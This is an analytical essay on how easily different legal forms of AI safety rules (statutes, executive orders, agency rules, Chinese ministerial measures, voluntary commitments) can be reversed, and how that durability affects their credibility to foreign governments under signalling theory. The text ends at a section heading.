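# Legal durability of AI safety rules and its effect on their credibility abroad

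## What makes an AI rule easy or hard to undo

Governments regulate AI developers mostly for domestic reasons, such as preventing fraud, discrimination or cyberattacks. The more ambitious rules aim to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. These rules also give other governments some evidence that a state takes the risk seriously, because restricting its own companies slows its progress in a technology its rivals also want. Two states that doubt each other's restraint may look for such evidence before they restrain themselves. However, many AI rules are easy for a new government to remove, so it is unclear how much a foreign government can infer from them.

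A signal is an act from which another government can learn something about the actor's beliefs or intentions. An observer abroad may want to learn from an American AI rule both whether the present administration is concerned about AI risk and whether the rule will still bind American companies in, say, five years. An executive order that loses a president support among technology companies can be good evidence of concern even if everyone expects a successor to revoke it, but it is poor evidence about the law in five years. An old statute that still binds companies can be better evidence about future law than about present concern, because it reflects the views of the legislators who passed it, and the people now in office might repeal it if they had the votes. Signalling models, in which an observer infers a hidden trait from behaviour that requires a sacrifice, make this distinction precise.

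Durability means how likely a rule is to stay in force, in substance, over a given period, especially after a change of government. A reversal is any act or lapse that removes a rule's effect, whether by revocation, repeal, weakening, postponement or expiry. Durability depends heavily on the rule's legal form, which may be a statute, an executive order, an administrative measure or a voluntary commitment. Legal form matters largely because it determines the veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before the rule can change. The number of veto players is only a rough measure of how hard a rule is to undo, because two legislative chambers may act almost as one when the same party controls both but can block each other for years when rival parties control them.

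### Statutes in the United States and the European Union

Passing or repealing a US federal statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Richards (2021) points out in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that only a later enactment can alter a statute. Senate rules usually let opponents hold up a bill that has fewer than 60 of 100 votes, so a narrow majority may be unable to repeal a safety statute. Congress also faces no deadline to vote on repeal. Courts interpret the statute and can strike it down if it breaches the Constitution, but they cannot stop a later Congress from repealing it.

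This protection covers only what is in the statute's text. Many statutes give the president or an agency a power without requiring anyone to use it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, authorises the president to control exports of sensitive technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, describes how one administration used that act to regulate exports of AI chips and the next announced that it would drop the regulation, while the act itself stayed in place. A foreign government judging a rule's durability therefore has to check whether the duty on developers is in the statute or in a regulation an agency issued under it.

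The closest European counterpart is an EU regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, must both adopt it. Amending or repealing it takes the same steps. Because the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposals, Parliament and the Council can ask for a repeal but ordinarily cannot start one. A normal Council vote requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so an election in one country changes only one minister's vote. The Court of Justice can annul a regulation, or a later act amending it, if the institutions exceeded their powers or broke an essential procedural requirement.

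Even so, the EU's three lawmaking institutions can change a law quickly when they are willing. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took about three years to go from proposal to adoption, but a postponement of some of its obligations was proposed in November 2025 and became law in mid-2026. Reopening a law can also add restrictions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, added a ninth prohibited practice, which includes apps that make fake nude images, to the eight whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025.

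### Executive orders

An executive order is a written directive by which the US president sets policy, using powers from the Constitution or Congress. A 1962 order by President Kennedy requires the White House budget office and the attorney general to review drafts. Richards notes, however, that presidents have issued significant orders without following this procedure, and that Kennedy's order specifies no consequence for skipping it.

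An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once with a signature, without consulting Congress or the courts. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Federal Register (2025) lists it among dozens of revocations.

Such reversals can continue across several presidencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces a requirement that federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in April 1992, Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each of the three reversals came within about a month of the inauguration of a president from the other party, so a foreign observer could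 have predicted it from the election result.

Congress could in principle make an order last by writing its content into a statute. It can also nullify an order that rests on a power it delegated, though a president who likes the order will veto the attempt. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified less than 4% of executive orders. Courts can strike down an order that the president lacked the authority to issue, as a federal appeals court did in 1996 to Clinton's order barring government contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. But courts offer little help to anyone who wants to keep an order that a new president has lawfully revoked.

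### Agency rules and guidance

US agencies write much of the detailed regulation that companies face. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency issuing a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comment, respond to significant comments and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), quoted in Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), that agencies must generally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue it. In practice, repeal takes months, and often more than a year.

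Judges then examine the result. As Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain, courts apply the same scrutiny to a repeal as to a new rule. The agency may change its mind, but it must:

- explain the departure from its earlier policy and give good reasons for it;
- deal with any earlier factual findings that point the other way;
- consider the people and companies that relied on the old rule.

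A court can set the repeal aside if it finds the explanation inadequate, but only after someone sues. Companies that the safety rule burdened have little reason to defend it, so the plaintiffs would probably be state governments or advocacy groups, which would have to show that the repeal harms them.

Guidance is much weaker. An agency uses it to explain how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, without creating new legal duties. The agency can issue or withdraw guidance without seeking public comment. If an AI safety standard exists only as guidance, a new agency head can drop it almost as easily as a new president can revoke an executive order.

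The gap between rules and guidance has narrowed since January 2025. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public comment for "good cause", and it exempts certain subjects, including military and foreign affairs functions. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe how agencies have stretched these exceptions, mostly to deregulate. They cite the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Many such rules take effect immediately, so a company may stop complying with the old rule long before a judge reviews the new one.

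Courts still review agencies' claims that they can skip public comment. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed the procedure for immigration appeals without first taking comment, relying partly on the foreign affairs exception. A federal district court rejected that argument because it would cover nearly any immigration rule, and vacated parts of the change. The government has appealed. The outcome matters for AI because officials can connect many AI rules, especially those on chips and model exports, to foreign affairs or national security.

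### Chinese ministerial measures

Much of China's AI regulation consists of departmental rules, which ministries and similar central agencies issue. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an agency's leaders decide on a rule at a meeting and the head of the agency signs it, without a vote by the legislature. An agency may add to the obligations of citizens or companies only if a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, China's cabinet, provides a basis for it. Drafters generally have to publish the draft for at least 30 days of public comment unless it must stay secret, according to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). The *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017) also require officials to report major economic and social rules to the Communist Party committee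 at the same level.

The ministry can override its own rule with a newer one, and the State Council can modify or annul any departmental rule it considers inappropriate. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most national laws, cannot annul such a rule outright, according to *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024), an analysis by NPC Observer, a publication that follows the Chinese legislature. Since November 2024 the Justice Ministry has had to review newly filed rules, normally within two months, and it can demand changes to rules that are obsolete or depart from the Party leadership's major decisions. Courts are not among the bodies that the Legislation Law allows to annul a rule.

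When a US executive order is revoked, it is usually because a rival party has won an election. China has no such turnover, so the survival of a departmental rule depends on whether the Party leadership still wants it, and outsiders can learn little about that from the rule's legal form. Comparing the two by their number of formal veto players, which makes them look about equally fragile, is therefore somewhat misleading. The line between Party and ministry is also not always firm. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), for example, the State Cryptography Administration is a Party entity with only a nominal state identity, yet it can issue binding rules.

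### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a promise that creates no legal duty, so any signatory can leave or quietly stop complying without asking anyone. In September 2026, technology executives signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" while President Trump signed an order making that phrase the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Neither document needed a vote in Congress. Courts can do little to enforce a bare promise, though the parties can write one into a contract, and a company that misleads customers about its practices may face a consumer-protection claim.

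Some commitments are backed by law. Under the AI Pact, the European Commission invites companies to follow key obligations of the AI Act voluntarily. A company can leave the Pact, but it will still have to meet the Act's obligations once they apply.

| Legal form | Who makes it | Who must agree to undo it | Time to undo it | What courts can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | The same, or two thirds of each chamber against a veto | No fixed limit; often years | Interpret it; strike it down if unconstitutional |
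| EU regulation | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt | The same three institutions | Under a year if all agree; otherwise years | Court of Justice can annul it or its amendment |
| US executive order | President | The sitting president alone | One day | Block an order that exceeds presidential power |
| US agency rule after public comment | Agency, using power from Congress | The agency, after a new round of comment; or Congress by statute | Months to years; much less if an exception applies | Set aside a repeal that lacks good reasons or proper procedure |
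| US agency guidance | Agency | The agency alone | Days | Little, since guidance has no legal force |
| Chinese ministerial measure | Ministry, with a basis in higher law | The ministry or the State Council | Usually at least 30 days for comment on a new rule | No power to annul |
| Voluntary commitment | The signatories | Each signatory for itself | Immediate | Little, unless a contract or consumer law applies |

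### Rules that stay on the books and stop working

The table describes formal durability. A rule can also lose its effect while most or all of its text remains, and observers who watch only for repeals will miss this.

Postponement looks like the mildest method. The duty remains in the law, but companies do not have to meet it yet, and opponents gain time to weaken it further. Bowers and Sheffner cite US court decisions that treat delaying a published rule's start date as equivalent to amending or repealing it, so the agency generally needs to follow the full comment procedure for the delay as well.

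Congress can also block a rule by withholding money, since an office that evaluates AI models cannot do so without staff. It has often used its control of spending against executive orders it did not formally repeal. Richards gives the example of a Legal Examining Unit for the civil service, provided for in a 1943 order by President Franklin Roosevelt. Congress repeatedly passed spending laws that forbade using any funds to establish it. If an executive order or agency rule rests on a statute that Congress allows to expire, officials may also lose the authority to apply it, even though the rule itself has not changed.

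Lawmakers sometimes include a sunset clause in a rule, which makes it expire on a set date unless they renew it. They can also include a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine the rule by a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile.

An agency can also undo a rule in practice by not enforcing it, and the AI Diffusion Rule is an unusually well-documented case. The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced AI models. Companies had to start complying on 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and that it planned to rescind it. The rule covered exports, not how companies build AI at home, but an agency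 could abandon a domestic safety rule in much the same way.

The formal rescission did not follow for a year and a half. In June 2025 a Semiconductor Industry Association official complained of "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that the press release was only a first step towards a proper rulemaking. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to pursue violations of export law.

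Pillsbury's warning suggests one way in which durability on paper still matters. As long as a rule's text survives, a later administration can begin enforcing it without persuading Congress or starting a new rulemaking. That possibility ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission took effect on the day of publication, with public comment to follow. The AI Diffusion Rule had been law for 22 months, and the department stated that it had never enforced the rule. A foreign government that looked up American export regulations in the summer of 2026 would have found a worldwide licence requirement, but would have learned more about actual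 policy from the press release.

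## What signalling theory says about reversible rules

A government that wants its rivals to slow their AI development has a reason to sound worried about AI risk even if it isn't. The rivals know this, so they discount what it says. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, states the general problem that an actor cannot credibly reveal private information while others know it has an incentive to bluff. The usual solution is to make a sacrifice so large that an insincere government would not copy it.

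In signalling theory, a sender's type is the hidden trait that an observer wants to learn. Here the type is whether a government is sincerely concerned about AI risk. If only concerned governments adopt a rule, the rule separates the types, and an observer who sees it knows that the government is concerned. If both types adopt it, they pool, and the observer learns nothing. Most real rules probably fall in between, because concerned governments are more likely than unconcerned ones to adopt them but don't always do so.

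Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that even costless statements by an adversary can still change what a threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions. The paper models a crisis in which the threatened state can realign its alliances or build arms as well as fight or back down. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that costless communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. If two governments both fear losing control of advanced AI, a plain statement of concern should carry more weight between them than it would in a border dispute.

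### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a cost that they incur only if they later break their word. A public pledge does this if voters punish leaders who go back on it. Leaders can also sink costs by incurring costs upfront that they cannot recover, as when a state mobilises troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats to fight for distant interests believable.

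A sunk cost persuades only because an insincere government would not have spent the money. It does not change what the government will want to do later, since the money is gone either way. Tying hands does change the later choice, by penalising the government if it breaks its promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this also raises the risk of war. The logic ruling out bluffs does not seem to hold in every real case, which Fearon treats as a puzzle.

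Quek noticed that these two mechanisms differ in two respects at once, namely when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Crossing the two gives four kinds of cost:

- sunk costs, which the sender pays now whatever happens later;
- tied-hands costs, which the sender pays later and only after breaking its word;
- installment costs, which the sender pays later whatever happens;
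- reducible costs, which the sender pays now but can offset by keeping its word.

If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that threatens war, because they would make the war less damaging. In Quek's example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received intelligence that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and he proposed a settlement shortly afterwards. The orders did little to improve America's chances of winning a war, but they made the American threat to fight more believable.

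Real signals usually combine several of these costs. Politicians lose some support when they adopt an AI safety rule, but much of the rule's cost comes later, as companies test models, file reports and delay releases year after year. Quek argues that observers discount these installment costs once because they lie in the future, and again if the sender might stop bearing them. A signal of this kind may therefore need a separate tying-hands device to commit the sender to the later costs. A legal form that is hard to undo can serve this purpose for an AI rule.

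In December 2017 Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited through an online labour marketplace. They read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. High sunk costs raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, and high tied-hands costs raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. Low costs of either kind did not help. High installment costs raised the rating from 4.00 to 4.35, but the change was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs worked at both levels, raising the average rating from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high cost.

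These participants were judging a threat of war by an imaginary country, so the results are weak evidence about how officials would judge a promise of restraint. But low-cost signals did poorly, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. A president who has the votes in Congress to pass an AI safety statute but issues an executive order instead may invite that inference.

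### What each legal form costs a government

Every legal form imposes a mix of the four costs, and the proportions vary a good deal between rules. The table shows rough tendencies.

| Legal form | Sunk costs | Tied hands | Installment costs | Reducible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | High: long negotiations, concessions and lost support | High: repeal takes a new public vote | Often high, and hard to cancel | Testing facilities and staff, which pay off if the rule stays |
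| Executive order | Low to moderate: mainly opposition from industry | Some for the president who signed it, almost none for a successor | Last until a president revokes the order | The same, usually on a smaller scale |
| Administrative measure | Moderate: drafting, consultation and sometimes lawsuits | Moderate where courts review repeal, otherwise low | Last until the agency repeals the rule or stops enforcing it | The same |
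| Voluntary commitment | Very low | Reputation only | Whatever the signatories choose to keep paying | Small |

Companies, not the government, pay many of these costs. A rival still learns something from them because a government that burdens its own companies loses their support and may lose some of its technological lead. If a government does not mind either loss, because it already dislikes the companies or thinks the technology unimportant, the same rule is weaker evidence that it is worried about AI risk.

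Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four costs to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their examples of tying hands include policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models. They count licensing requirements, registration requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. They class tools to account for the chips in data centres and sustained verification of AI systems as installment costs. Investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, is their example of a reducible cost.

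This scheme sorts policies by what they require and leaves out how easily a government can undo them, which matters a great deal for licensing. The political fight to create a licensing requirement is a sunk cost. But the burden on companies lasts only as long as the requirement does, so if a new president can end it in a day, a rival should give little weight to the future burden.

The CSET brief examines signals about military AI, "democratic AI" (the US government's effort to build human rights and privacy into the technology) and companies' release of large language models. It warns that signals can cause harm their senders did not intend. By promoting democratic AI, for example, the United States risks a rift with partners who do not share those values, as well as accusations of hypocrisy. The brief also notes that governments and companies send some signals unintentionally. Many AI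 rules are probably unintentional signals, since their aims are mostly domestic. This may make them more believable abroad, because a government that was not thinking about foreign observers had no reason to bluff.

### Why durability might be essential

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It considers a scenario in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance that lets it get its way on any issue. Patell and Guest are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might attack first to prevent it.

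They model this as a game with three steps:

1. The leading state, which privately knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c.
3. If the rival holds back, the leading state becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. Exploitation is worth V_D to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

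Sunk costs cannot separate the types in this game. Suppose that c is 10 and V_D is 50. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of at most 10 for a signal that prevents an attack, because it would lose only 10 if attacked. An aggressive government would accept up to 60, because the signal saves it the same 10 and lets it gain 50 afterwards. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a government bears them whether or not it exploits its dominance.

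Tying hands can solve the problem without revealing the government's type. If exploitation brought a penalty of at least 50, even an aggressive government would gain nothing by exploiting its position. Both types would then send the signal and neither would exploit its position, so the rival could safely hold back. Tying hands can also reveal the type, but only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than become dominant without using its dominance, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up.

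Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries' disapproval would also matter less to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

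So far the leading state's type has stayed fixed. In reality it can change after the signal, through an election, new personnel or a change of mind, which Patell and Guest call a type shift. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it becomes dominant. A rival that holds back then faces an expected loss of p × V_B, while attacking costs it c. It therefore holds back only if

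p ≤ c/V_B.

With c = 10 and V_B = 100, the rival holds back only if p is at most 0.10. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that another party will take office and a one-in-three chance that the new government would be aggressive. Then p is about 0.17, and the rival attacks even though it fully trusts the present government.

This calculation generously assumes that the rival fully trusts the present government. If the rival is only 95% sure that the government is restrained today, the chance of eventually facing an aggressive one is 0.05 + 0.95p. That chance stays at or below 0.10 only if p is no higher than about 0.05.

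The condition also assumes that an aggressive government would exploit its dominance. If a penalty of 50 still applied to a new government, exploitation would not be worthwhile and the rival could ignore p. But if a successor can cancel a rule with a signature, the rule adds little to the penalty for exploitation, and the rival has to worry about who wins the next election. The election matters less to the rival if the rule binds whoever takes office.

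Patell and Guest note that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does, so a rule with a planned end could be enough if it lasts that long. However, a type shift can come sooner than an election. The Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight, then in June 2026 issued one of its own, which Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes as the first federal review framework for frontier AI models. This change was towards more oversight, but it came in the middle of a term, and a foreign government that relied on the electoral calendar would not have expected it.

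### What changes when both sides face the danger

Patell and Guest model a promise not to exploit AI dominance. An AI safety rule usually concerns a different danger, such as an accident, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, which could harm both the rival and the country that made the rule. This difference undermines the argument against sunk costs.

In the dominance game, an aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from being believed. When the danger is shared, a concerned government also wants the rule because it expects the rule to make its own people safer. Suppose a government that adopts the rule loses 30 in growth and political support. Either type of government would gain 20 if the rival responded by restraining its own developers, and a concerned government values the extra safety at 25. Adopting the rule therefore leaves a concerned government 15 better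 off and an unconcerned one 10 worse off. With these gains, only a concerned government would adopt the rule if the loss were between 20 and 45, even if a later government were free to repeal it.

But an unconcerned government might want the rival to slow down so that it can get ahead, and a successful bluff would then be worth more than 20. Reversibility can also reduce what the bluffer loses. A president could sign an order, wait for the rival to restrain its developers and then revoke the order, losing only a small part of the 30. A rule is therefore weak evidence of its author's beliefs if the author might plausibly undo it. A rule that only a political opponent would undo can be good evidence of those beliefs and still be a poor guide to future policy.

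The rival also has less at stake. If it restrains its developers and the other government then drops its rule, the rival loses some commercial or military ground but probably survives. The type-shift condition can be adapted by letting c stand for the rival's loss from an unrestrained race, which it suffers if it refuses to trust the other side. If c stays at 10 and the loss from misplaced trust is 20 instead of 100, the highest acceptable chance of a reversal rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so a much less durable rule might be enough.

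### Evidence of belief without a promise

A rule works as a promise if it makes a government's future behaviour more predictable. It works as evidence of belief if concerned governments are more likely than unconcerned ones to adopt it. A rule can do either without the other. In the dominance game, a large enough penalty gives the rival a reliable promise but no evidence of whether the government is concerned. An executive order that loses a president political support is good evidence of belief even if a successor can revoke it, because revocation does not restore the lost support. However, it is a very weak promise because it can be revoked.

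Political scientists have made a similar argument about treaties and international organisations. *International institutions* (Martin 2017) calls them weak commitments because they can impose only limited penalties on members that break the rules. But they can also make joining burdensome, and then membership is a signal. An earlier draft, *International Institutions* (Martin 2010), sets this out as a game. A state decides whether to join an institution, a partner decides whether to cooperate with the state, and the state then either cooperates or cheats. The penalty for cheating is enough to deter reliable states but not unreliable ones.

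The result depends on how hard it is to join. If joining is easy, unreliable states join too, and some of them cheat partners who trusted them. If it is moderately hard, only reliable states join, and the partner can trust every member even though the penalty is weak. If it is very hard, no state joins, not even those that would have kept their word. A safety rule that is moderately hard to adopt could therefore be good evidence of reliability despite being easy to revoke, as long as the government that adopted it is still in office. This condition is needed because states in Martin's model do not change type between joining and cooperating.

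The research on real treaties that Martin reviews points in both directions. Jana von Stein studied an International Monetary Fund provision under which states give up certain currency practices, and concluded that signing up constrained states little beyond the factors that had led them to sign. This suggests that the provision mainly picked out states that would have complied anyway. Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment responds to bilateral investment treaties only once both countries have ratified them, not when they have only signed. This suggests that investors care about commitment, but ratification often takes more political effort than signing, so it may also be better evidence of belief.

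Reversibility has one advantage for an observer who wants to know what a government believes now. Each month that a president leaves in place an order they could easily revoke provides new evidence of the government's current views. The survival of an old statute provides much less, because statutes are harder to repeal.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps to separate a step's value as evidence from its durability. Suppose a foreign observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a government is concerned about AI risk. The observer also estimates how likely concerned and unconcerned governments are to take each of three steps, and uses Bayes' rule to update the 40% after seeing whether the government takes them. For an executive order, the estimates are 90% for a concerned government and 50% for an unconcerned one. The chance that the government is concerned and issues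 an order is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is unconcerned and issues one is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Seeing an order therefore raises the observer's estimate that the government is concerned from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 55%.

| Step | Chance a concerned government takes it | Chance an unconcerned government takes it | Chance the government is concerned, if it takes the step | Chance the government is concerned, if it does not |
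|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Executive order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Statute | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The statute is the best evidence because a concerned government is five times as likely as an unconcerned one to pass it. For the voluntary commitment the ratio is only about 1.2, so the observer learns very little from it. Legal form is only a rough guide to this ratio. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 has only voluntary provisions on sharing models with the government. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, most major developers already had agreements with the Commerce Department to test their models before release. An unconcerned government might well have issued such an order, so on those provisions alone an observer should probably treat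 it more like a voluntary commitment.

The figures in the table don't depend on how long a rule lasts, so the chance that a rule survives has to be calculated separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another party takes office at the end of the term, that a new governing party would revoke the order 90% of the time and repeal the statute 10% of the time, and that both rules stay in force if the party doesn't change. The order then survives with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the statute with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The chance that a government issuing an order is concerned is also 0.55, but this is a coincidence.

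If a new party taking office were certain to revoke the order, the order's chance of survival would fall to 0.50, but the observer should still put the chance that the issuing government is concerned at 0.55. That second estimate should fall only if unconcerned governments began to issue orders more freely because they expected their successors to revoke them, since an order would then be weaker evidence of concern.

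An observer can apply the type-shift condition to these survival rates by treating the loss of the rule as the event the rival fears. The chance of losing the rule is 0.45 for the order and 0.05 for the statute. In the dominance game, the rival can accept a risk of at most 0.10, so only the statute is durable enough. If the danger is shared and the limit is 0.50, both are durable enough, though the order only narrowly. Whether an executive order is durable enough to reassure a rival therefore depends heavily on how much the rival would lose if a new president revoked it.

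### What an absent statute means

In the example, the absence of an executive order lowers the chance that the government is concerned from 0.40 to 0.12. The absence of a statute lowers it only to 0.27, even though the presence of a statute is much stronger evidence of concern than the presence of an order. A president can issue an order alone, so a concerned president usually does, but a concerned government often fails to pass a statute for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

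In a neighbouring field, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could signal restraint by giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. Members of Congress introduced bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. Patell and Guest think this may reflect the conflicting interests of presidents and Congress over who has the authority to go to war. A rival would be wrong to take the failures as proof that Washington wanted to be free to attack.

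The absence of a statute is weaker evidence that a government is unconcerned when legislation is hard to pass. Suppose that a concerned government manages to pass an AI safety statute only 20% of the time and an unconcerned one 4% of the time. The ratio is still five to one, so a statute would raise the probability of a concerned government from 0.40 to 0.77, as before, but its absence would lower that probability only to 0.36. In a parliamentary system with a secure majority, where a concerned government might pass a statute 90% of the time and an unconcerned one 10%, the absence of a statute would lower the probability to 0.07.

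## Sunset and review clauses: when a planned end weakens a promise

A legislature that passes an AI statute has to decide how easily officials can change it later. A statute that is easy to change is less reassuring to other countries, but one that officials can hardly change may go out of date and lose its supporters. AI rules face this problem sooner than most because the technology changes quickly.

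The standard example is a compute threshold, which limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is fairly easy to measure and roughly tracks capability. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that would have worried the people who chose it. Cheaper chips also bring a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold. The rule's opponents can then argue, with some justification, for scrapping it.

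The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but the change would take effect only once a joint resolution approving it became law. This stops a secretary from raising the threshold until it covers nobody, but also from lowering it quickly if smaller models become dangerous. If Congress let the department adjust the threshold within limits, a hostile secretary could weaken the rule more easily, but Congress would have less reason to abandon it.

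### Why flexible treaties can last longer

Political scientists have studied this trade-off mostly in treaties. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that an agreement can last longer if it has an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but each government faces unpredictable pressure from domestic industries to raise them. In each period a government can comply, invoke the escape clause and accept a penalty, or cheat, which ends cooperation for good.

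Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values future cooperation at 20. Breaking the rules gains it 2 in an ordinary year and 30 in a crisis year. Without an escape clause, it complies in ordinary years and abandons the agreement in the first crisis. If one year in ten brings a crisis, the agreement has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, even if the other country never has a crisis. What an escape clause does depends on the penalty:

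- With a penalty of 10, the government pays in crisis years and then returns to compliance.
- With a penalty of 1, it escapes every year, because even an ordinary year's gain is larger than the penalty.
- With a penalty of 25, it still abandons the agreement in a crisis, because staying in costs more than cooperation is worth.

The history of the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, supports the claim that governments respond to the size of the penalty. A country that used the GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping duties, which carried a smaller penalty, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. These figures don't show how long the GATT would have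 lasted without an escape clause.

Rosendorff and Milner regard sunset provisions and planned renegotiation as more burdensome kinds of flexibility. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains why states might choose them anyway. In this model, two states know how much they will gain from an agreement in total but not how the gain will divide between them. They learn by watching the results, although unrelated events such as a good harvest make the agreement's effects hard to isolate. A short first agreement lets them correct a lopsided division before they commit for longer. This is worth the effort of renegotiating if the division is very uncertain, but less so if unrelated events make the results too hard to interpret.

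As Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation*, the United States first proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last indefinitely. Its European allies feared for their security and their industries, and an Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. By 1995 the allies had dropped their objections, and the parties extended it indefinitely.

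Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a planned end can make a promise more credible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas for a limited period because growing African producers would not accept Brazil's dominance forever. Cooperation outlived each agreement, with members redrawing the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. The coffee cartel eventually ended, which Koremenos counts as a success because it had solved its members' problems. When an AI rule expires, a rival might find it hard to tell whether the problem was solved or the rule's makers lost interest.

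### Rules that no foreign state has agreed

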